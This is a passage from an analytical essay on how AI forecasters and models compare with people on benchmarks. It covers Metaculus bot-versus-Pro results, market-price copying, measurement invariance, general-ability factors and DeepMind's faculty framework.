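Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price from ten days before their answers are due, so a system could score well by repeating it. Good Judgment cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better. For example, they held at 100% before the September 2025 rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. But the test covers only about a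 dozen decisions, and raising a forecast from 92% to 100% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.006.

Dominus tested the copying objection by calculating what a forecaster would score by submitting the displayed price unchanged. In August 2026, that score was 70.9 on the published scale.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
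| Copying the market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| The institute's own models, with the displayed price (median) | 68.1 |
| The institute's own models, without it (median) | 51.5 |

Without the market price, the institute's own models did barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, they did much better, but still worse than if they had simply copied it. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. For most AI systems on the leaderboard, a respectable score on market questions is therefore mainly evidence that they can use the market price.

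Cassi's score is higher than copying market prices can explain, even if its system looked up a fresh price on the due date. Cassi does use prices. Bastani and colleagues report that an earlier version compared its forecast with the market's and had a language model reconsider any large disagreement, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. But the superforecasters also saw prices and cited them in some of their written explanations.

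Dominus is cautious about both leaders. In separate tests, the p-values for beating the market were 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters, but neither result is significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures still deserve attention because others had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, so its score probably includes some luck.

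Seeing the same market prices also makes it easier for AI systems to match human forecasters. Two forecasters who copy the market price get identical scores, even if one would be far better without it. A round that hid prices from both people and AI systems would be a stronger test of judgment, but less realistic.

### Ten Pros against ten bots

Metaculus avoids several of these problems by having people and bots answer the same new questions each season. Its Pro Forecasters have excellent records on the platform and explain their reasoning clearly. Ten of them have three days for each question, and they can see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots answer in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

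Metaculus ranks the bots on a separate set of questions and combines the best ten into a team. This is the select-then-retest method from the section on sample sizes. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pro team.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
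| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team gave the eventual outcome a probability that was on average 18% lower than the Pros', in relative terms. By spring 2026, it was about 1% lower. Good Judgment's July post had cited earlier Metaculus seasons, in which Pros led "by a large margin". The lead was no longer large in the spring results, which Wilson (2026) published in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

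The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer interval in the table follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. It is much wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is weaker evidence of equality even though its gap is smaller. If Metaculus had chosen a margin of 5 points in advance, the spring result would have passed an equivalence test and the summer result would narrowly have failed. Metaculus warns against confusing the spring result with a tie.

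In spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, which the average score doesn't show. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, the Pros would have won at least that many only about once in 200 seasons. Their average lead was still small because many of the bots' wins were larger. If the Pros won by 10 points on average, for example, the bots must have won by about 14. This would happen if the Pros were more confident and usually right, as in the example of 90% against 80%. Someone who needs the better forecast on a typical question would still have chosen the Pros, but someone worried about rare, serious mistakes had little reason to prefer either team.

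In spring, the bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions (+3.5) but worse on yes-or-no (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0). With only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions, these differences could easily be luck.

### Nine of ten Pros, then four

Metaculus also ranked Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, even though the gap between the teams was only 1.25 points. The ranking uses peer scores, which compare each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. The ten Pros averaged 22.6 points per question, while the eight bot-team members that made the top 20 averaged 18.0. Combining forecasts closed most of that 4.6-point gap.

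Combining forecasts helps most when forecasters make different mistakes. The Pros had already seen each other's forecasts, so taking a median may have corrected less. The benefit is limited for bots too. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, far worse than the best ten.

The phrase "nine of ten" also depends on how Metaculus ranks people. It uses total points, so a bot that misses questions falls behind.

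| Forecaster | Place | Questions answered | Total points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro D | 4th | 99 | 2,314 | 23.4 |
| Pro I | 9th | 98 | 2,016 | 20.6 |
| GreeneiBot2 | 10th | 94 | 1,926 | 20.5 |
| Pro J | 12th | 99 | 1,840 | 18.6 |
| Preseen-Chestnut (bot) | 15th | 71 | 1,644 | 23.2 |

Only four of the ten Pros had a higher average than Preseen-Chestnut. Ranking by total is sensible, because a high average over fewer questions is more likely to be luck, and a forecaster who often fails to answer is less useful. But in the same data, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot if missed questions count against a bot, and at most four do if they don't.

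In summer, four Pros outscored every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The team results hardly changed, and luck could account for much of the shift in the individual rankings. In spring, about four more points per question would have lifted GreeneiBot2 above all but four of the Pros, and the 95% interval for its average was about 6 points either way. The best summer bot also came from a field of 274, up from 173, so it probably benefited from slightly more luck.

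Nine Pros scored higher than every bot, but their results are not nine independent pieces of evidence, because they all answered the same questions and could read each other's comments. One good argument about one surprising event could have raised all their scores.

For an organisation choosing between a panel of Pros and a panel of bots, the team result is the relevant one, and it is consistent with either panel being several points better. The individual ranking is more useful for choosing a single forecaster. It suggests that a Pro was the safer choice in spring, but it can't reliably identify the best Pro or the best bot.

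### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots forecast about fifty questions per season, but many entrants answer only a few. A bot's percentile therefore depends heavily on whether the comparison group is all entrants or only regular participants (those who forecast on more than 75% of the questions). The table shows the results of simple bots that Metaculus built around standard models (Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026).

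| Cup | Bot's place | All entrants | Share of them it beat | Regular participants | Share of them it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | 551 | 93% | 51 | 28% |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd | 539 | 96% | 42 | 46% |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | 1,130 | 97% | 54 | 40% |

In summer 2025, the bot ranked in the top tenth of all entrants but in the bottom third of regular participants. All 36 forecasters ahead of it were regulars.

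Whether a bot appears to improve can depend on which group it is compared with. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, Metaculus's bot fell from 23rd to 33rd place, and from the 46th to the 40th percentile of regular participants. Its percentile among all entrants rose from 96 to 97 because the number of entrants had doubled.

Near the top, the choice of group matters much less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, and an AI from the company Preseen came third, which is in the top tenth of either group. In the summer contest that followed, which was still under way in late August, bots then held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. With only about fifty questions, a few surprising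 events can decide the order.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites ForecastBench and the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. The evidence shows that the best AI systems are no longer clearly behind, but nobody has yet run the equivalence test needed to call them equal. Alexander also limits the claim to questions about whether something will happen. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

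## What a top score says about general ability

An AI system that beat every human forecaster would have shown that it can forecast. A person with that record would probably be good at many other things, but the AI system might still be unable to read an X-ray or run a company. Some top scores don't even support the claim that a system is good at the tested task, because they depend on how researchers scored the test.

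### When the scoring favours the model

One such score comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well language models predict people's ratings of behaviour, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. The study combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. It compared the models with 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and scored both by how close they came to the group's average rating. GPT-4.5 was off by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 people.

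But the model and the people had different tasks. The researchers asked the model to estimate the average rating to two decimal places, but asked the people for their own opinions in whole numbers. Someone who knew exactly how most Americans feel about singing on a bus, but disagreed with them, lost accuracy by answering honestly.

Judging by the study's figures, this matters a lot. The average for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32, based on about 40 ratings, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a typical honest answer was about 1.6 points from the average, more than twice the model's error.

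The decimals matter less, since GPT-4.5 beat 553 of the 555 people even after the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, which raised its error to 0.75 points. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the people, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take to be a shared norm, not a personal taste. That is partly true, but the tasks still differ, and they suggest that future studies give people and AI the same task. Paying people to predict the average rating would show how many of them GPT-4.5 beats at that task.

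The model is still impressively accurate. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages, and a visitor who wants to know how strangers will react to singing on a bus needs the average, not one person's opinion. It also made some odd mistakes, such as giving reading in church 2.7 points when people gave it 6.4, perhaps because people were thinking of hymns and prayers. The other models tended to err in the same direction as GPT-4.5, so averaging several models would not remove these mistakes.

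### Beating people at ambiguous questions

A model can also score above people because the answer key is arbitrary. Suppose half the questions on a test have two defensible answers, but only one is marked correct in the key. A careful person gets all the clear questions right but only half of the ambiguous ones, and scores 75%. A model trained on similar data can learn which of the defensible answers is usually marked correct and score 100% without understanding the questions any better.

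*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in tests of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. Across 16 datasets, people averaged 77.6% and ranked fourth when compared with 13 models, the best of which scored 80.1%. The paper reports that models did best relative to people where the people disagreed most.

For example, people labelled the emotion in short messages and matched the key only 45.8% of the time. A complaint about having to laugh at customers' dull jokes could express sadness, anger or surprise. When they sorted scientific papers into topics, two people agreed no more than chance would predict. The people scored 49.2% on that task and the best model 84.6%. (The researchers also give 87.1% as the best model's score on emotions, but that is the same model's average over four English datasets,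 so the gap on emotions alone may be different.)

This objection doesn't apply to one of the models' leads. In English reranking (sorting search results by relevance), people agreed well with each other but scored 87.2%, against 96.4% for the best model. That looks like real skill at a useful task, but it is narrow, because the nine general-purpose language models tested scored 10 to 15 points below people at reranking across several languages, and GPT-5 scored 13 points below.

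Three of the HUME researchers did all the human labelling, with only 20 to 50 items per task, so the study can't show what share of people a model beats. Its advice to publish human agreement beside every score is still sound, because what a score of 85% means depends heavily on how much people agree on the answers.

### Why one high score predicts others in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general ability, *g*, underlay performance on all of them. The pattern has held up in many populations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. This component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, and it also predicts job performance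 and success in education.

Suppose two abilities are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. Someone at the 98th percentile on the first is, on average, at about the 84th on the second, and has an 88% chance of being above the median. An employer may therefore learn something about a candidate's planning ability from a mathematics exam.

Psychologists disagree about why scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Others explain the correlations without a single underlying ability. For example, different tests may draw on overlapping skills, or skills may help each other grow during childhood. An employer who judges a person's general ability from a test score doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but anyone who judges a machine this way does, because a machine has no human brain and had no childhood.

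### Is there a general factor in models?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 within the same category. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in models' results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. By these measures, the general factor is at least as strong in models as in people.

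Progress over time produces part of this correlation. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks spanning many years show higher correlations for this reason.

Krakauer tried to reduce the effect by splitting models into periods and comparing their scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. Krakauer suggests that models may be specialising, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. With that few, the first component would explain around 60% of the variation even in random numbers.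 The fall from 92% is therefore very weak evidence that the general factor has declined.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides better evidence of specialisation. It found a large general component in benchmark scores and a second component that was borderline significant. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks, in which they act over many steps, but bad at vision and mathematics. "Claudiness", the name for this second component, refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

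Even if models' scores shared a perfect general factor, a model could still rank high against people on some abilities and low on others. Three imaginary models, ranked against people, illustrate this.

| | Mathematics | Interpreting pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80th percentile | 2nd |
| Model B | 95th percentile | 5th |
| Model C | 99.9th percentile | 10th |

The models rank in the same order on both abilities, so the rank correlation is 1. If model C beats A and B at mathematics, we can predict that it also beats them at interpreting pictures. We can't predict that it beats most people at both, because it trails nine people in ten at interpreting pictures. The correlation only compares models with each other, and a claim of general ability requires comparing a model with people.

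### Whether a test measures the same ability

A percentile means the same thing for a model as for a person only if the test measures the same ability in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and according to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), no comparison between two populations is valid without it. In a simple version, the score on an item is

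score = baseline + loading × ability + noise

The loading is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Strong invariance requires both the baseline and the loading to be the same in the two groups. A weaker form requires only equal loadings, and that isn't enough to compare levels of ability between groups.

Suppose an item has a loading of 10 in both groups, but a baseline of 40 for people and 60 for models, perhaps because its format suits models. A person who scores 70 has an ability of 3, while a model that scores 70 has an ability of 1. If human ability is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using the human baseline would place the model at the 99.9th percentile of people, but its ability is at the 84th.

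The clearest failures come from tests of personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports earlier work in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes suggested the opposite. However, these tests don't measure ability, and a model can't get a hard mathematics problem right just by being agreeable.

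Ability tests can also mislead, because the same test can measure different things in people and models. Haznitrama and colleagues showed this with a test of spatial working memory, in which the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. In people, the test mostly measured memory, because they had to remember which boxes they had opened. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record but had difficulty with the pictures, so the test mostly measured their use of visual information. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

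On Raven's matrices, a type of pattern puzzle, people did better with pictures and models did better with text. Nine people got about 44% right when the puzzles used text symbols, while an earlier study had put average human accuracy on the picture version at 81%. A test that used only the text version could therefore show the leading models above the human average, while one that used only pictures might show them below it.

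### Contamination and construct validity

Contamination, which means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, can also stop the test from measuring the model's ability, even if it still measures people's. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions it has never seen but has memorised the answers to half of the test, so it scores 80%. If people average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, contamination has moved the model from the 50th percentile to the 98th.

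Keeping questions private prevents this, but a model may still get a high score without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the text of a keynote lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, points out that a model can work out an answer from similar questions in its training data or use accidental clues in the test. In either case, the test lacks construct validity for that model, even if it is valid for people.

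One check is to change details that shouldn't matter. The lecturer and a colleague gave people and GPT models letter puzzles (if "abc" becomes "abd", what does "pqrs" become?) with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, while the models did substantially worse. Another check is to ask for the rule behind each answer. On a simplified version of the ARC puzzles, OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models gave the intended rule for about 70% of the puzzles they solved, compared with about 90% for people.

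Those models are old, and stronger ones may pass both checks. People also use shortcuts, as the remaining 10% shows, and a shortcut that works on every new question is hard to distinguish from ability. So a model that reaches a right answer by an unintended route may still have general ability, but researchers need to test it on more varied questions before they can claim that it does.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

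If a score on one ability can't represent the others, we can measure every major ability separately. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in March 2026. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties and two composite faculties that combine them.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | taking in and processing sensory information |
| Generation | producing speech, text, movements or computer actions |
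| Attention | focusing on what matters |
| Learning | gaining new knowledge or skills |
| Memory | storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | knowing and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | planning, resisting impulses, switching between ideas |
| Problem solving (composite) | finding solutions within particular domains |
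| Social cognition (composite) | understanding social situations and responding well |

The list covers only what a system can do, so a model gets full credit even if it uses a method no person would.

In the proposed evaluation, researchers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, stay private, vary in format, and range in difficulty from easy for people to the limit of human ability. An independent group should audit them. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

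Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary systems.

- The first is below the human median on at least one faculty. They expect such a system to struggle in at least some real situations.
- The second is above the median on all ten, and they expect it to do well in many situations.
- The third is at the 99th percentile on all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover.

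They add that even a highly representative sample probably won't capture the full range of human ability, so the third profile would need further scrutiny. In a footnote, they consider a stricter standard, in which the system has to equal or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty, but they warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The caption of their chart nevertheless describes the third system as above the sample maximum. The two standards differ considerably. In a sample of 1,000 people, a system at the 99th percentile on each of ten faculties can still trail ten people on each one, and if they are different people each time, 100 people beat it on at least one faculty.

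The choice of sample also limits what a top-percentile score means. "Levels of AGI" compares a system with skilled adults, but most people in this sample have no special training in any given task. A system at the 99th percentile for problem solving might still be worse than most engineers at engineering.

Proving the third profile would take a lot of data. A study with an 80% chance of confirming that a system is in the top 1% on each faculty has only an 11% chance of confirming it on all ten, if the results are independent. Some of the tests needed also don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues say there are large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many good existing benchmarks are public and therefore vulnerable to contamination.

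Their framework still improves on a single average because it lets a reader see where a system is weak. They also want researchers to report how quickly a system responds and how it tends to behave, as well as what it can do. They consider tests of the complete task essential for any particular use.

### The arithmetic of breadth

Being above the median on ten faculties may sound like a description of an ordinary person, but it is much rarer. If the faculties were independent, each person would have a one-in-two chance on each, and

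(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

so about one person in a thousand would qualify.

Human abilities are correlated, so scoring above the median on all ten faculties is more common than it would be if they were independent. Suppose scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. We can then treat each faculty score as the sum of a general part G, shared by all ten, and a part S specific to that faculty, with equal spread and an average of zero. A person is above the median on all ten if G + S is positive for every faculty, which means that −G is smaller than all ten values of S. These eleven numbers are independent and come from the same distribution, so the chance that −G is the smallest is 1/11.

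| Standard to meet on all ten faculties | If independent | If all correlations are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| In the top tenth | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 620 |
| In the top hundredth | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 100,000 |

The right-hand column is more realistic. With ten tests and correlations of 0.5, the first component explains 55% of the variation, which falls within the 40% to 60% range Krakauer gives for people.

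Ten out of eleven adults would therefore have the first of DeepMind's profiles, the one with a significant weakness. A system with the second profile would be broader than a typical human, even if it scored only at the 51st percentile on everything. A sample of 1,000 people would probably contain nobody with the third profile.

Scoring in the top 1% on one ability is a far lower standard than doing so on all ten. One person in 100 meets it in mathematics, and a pocket calculator would meet it in arithmetic. A person who scores that high on one ability is likely to be good at the other nine, but we know almost nothing about a model's other nine until someone tests them.

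### Uneven profiles, then and now

In 2024, Isaac Galatzer-Levy, who later worked on DeepMind's framework, and colleagues produced something like a profile of language models by giving them parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Most of the models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile for working memory, which the test measures with tasks such as repeating lists of numbers. Models that could process images scored at or below the 10th percentile for perceptual reasoning. In a person, such a gap would probably be reason for a neurological exam. The working-memory result also shows why invariance matters, since a model with the whole list in its input doesn't have to remember it as a person does.

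*A Definition of AGI*, which compares systems with a well-educated adult, gave GPT-5 57% in 2025. The total is the sum of its scores for ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-5 got all 10 for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A system that scored 5.7 on every ability would have the same total, but it would be useful for quite different things.

Both studies are now dated, and newer tests suggest that the size of the gap has changed more than its nature. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the best models of the GPT-5 generation matched or exceeded their human sample on text versions of all three tests, while most did worse with images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported results on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5, a strong model for reasoning and programming,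 scored 3.5%. Three people are enough to show that some people find the puzzles easy, and a gap of 85 points is too large to be luck.

SimpleBench has more than 200 text-based trick questions about everyday situations. Nine people without special knowledge averaged 83.7% on them. The benchmark's website used to say that these people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the makers have since crossed that sentence out.

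### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent evidence on simple tasks comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families of four, each with one original question, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variations on it.

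To pass a family on the main score, a model must answer all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and given four attempts they solved every family at least once. But they passed an average of only 85.8% of families on the main score. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for individual models.

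| Model | Families passed on the strict measure |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

Vision is again the weak point. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 58% of the prompts include an image, but that visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged positions, directions or paths, or miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text.

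Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8%, so the published figures don't show that people are more reliable than models at simple tasks. Yet the selection of questions favoured people, because the designers kept only original questions that at least three of four raters got right and that at least one of five older models got wrong at least once.

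The 90.8% can't be compared with Astra's 92.4% either, because the first is accuracy on single answers and the second is the share of families in which all 16 answers were right. A rater with a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would pass only 21% of families. Real people's mistakes aren't independent, so they would probably pass more. The same calculation gives 70% for Astra, but it passed 92.4% because its mistakes are concentrated in a few families.

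The concentration of a model's errors may matter more than their total number. People make careless slips almost anywhere, and a colleague can often catch them. A model that consistently misreads one kind of picture will do so for every customer who sends one. But a known weakness is easier to work around than random slips.

### Are current models already general?

People who see a top score as evidence of general ability can point to much more than one such score. Kelly and colleagues themselves open with gold-medal programming, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and a computer-checked formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Long proofs and large programs require planning, memory and noticing one's own mistakes, so success at them is evidence about several abilities. Programming skill also helps in other areas, because a model that can't do a task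 directly may be able to write a program that does it.

Models have also beaten champions at persuasion and virologists at questions about laboratory work, so the case doesn't depend on mathematics alone. No person is near the top of all these fields. The evidence is far stronger than it was in 2023, when researchers at Microsoft had already argued that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence because it could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law.

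A weakness in vision also doesn't rule out general intelligence. A blind mathematician would score near the bottom on any test with pictures, but nobody would doubt their general ability. Requiring a model to be above the median on all ten faculties is unreasonable, since ten in eleven people would fail too.

Sceptics reply that a blind person's difficulty has a known cause and a clear boundary. Models' failures can be harder to predict, because a model may read a complicated chart and miscount the mugs beside it. The keynote lecture quotes AI scholars who warn against treating olympiad scores as proof of expert mathematical reasoning, which also needs common sense and adaptability. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has long argued that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any general ability to learn new ones. Ilić and Gignac likewise think their general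 factor in models reflects achievement, meaning what a system has learned, rather than intelligence.

New mathematical results weaken the argument about training data, because a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. But they don't answer it completely, because computers can check proofs automatically, which lets a model practise on millions of problems and learn from its mistakes. Few managers or nurses get such clear feedback, and skill gained this way may not carry over to their work.

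The sceptics' other main argument is that most jobs still exist. If models had expert-level general ability, companies could presumably replace far more of their staff with them. Unreliability may partly explain why this hasn't happened. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent and can't be corrected, it has a less than even chance of finishing a 23-step job without a mistake. Rojas makes the same point about AI agents that work unsupervised.

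Employment is a slow and indirect measure of ability, though, because companies take years to reorganise, laws require a human signature on some decisions, and customers may prefer to deal with a person. Accounting firms would still employ people a year after a perfect digital accountant became available. Like an exam score, the fact that people still do a job is only weak evidence of whether models can do it.

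Some of the disagreement is about what "general" means. If it means a high average over many kinds of task, the best models have a strong claim to general ability, at least for work done in text and code. If it means having no serious weakness, their poor results on pictures count against them, and nobody has tested them properly on several other faculties. Under the second meaning, more olympiad medals won't settle the matter without tests of the weakest faculties and trials in which models do whole jobs for months alongside people who do the same work.
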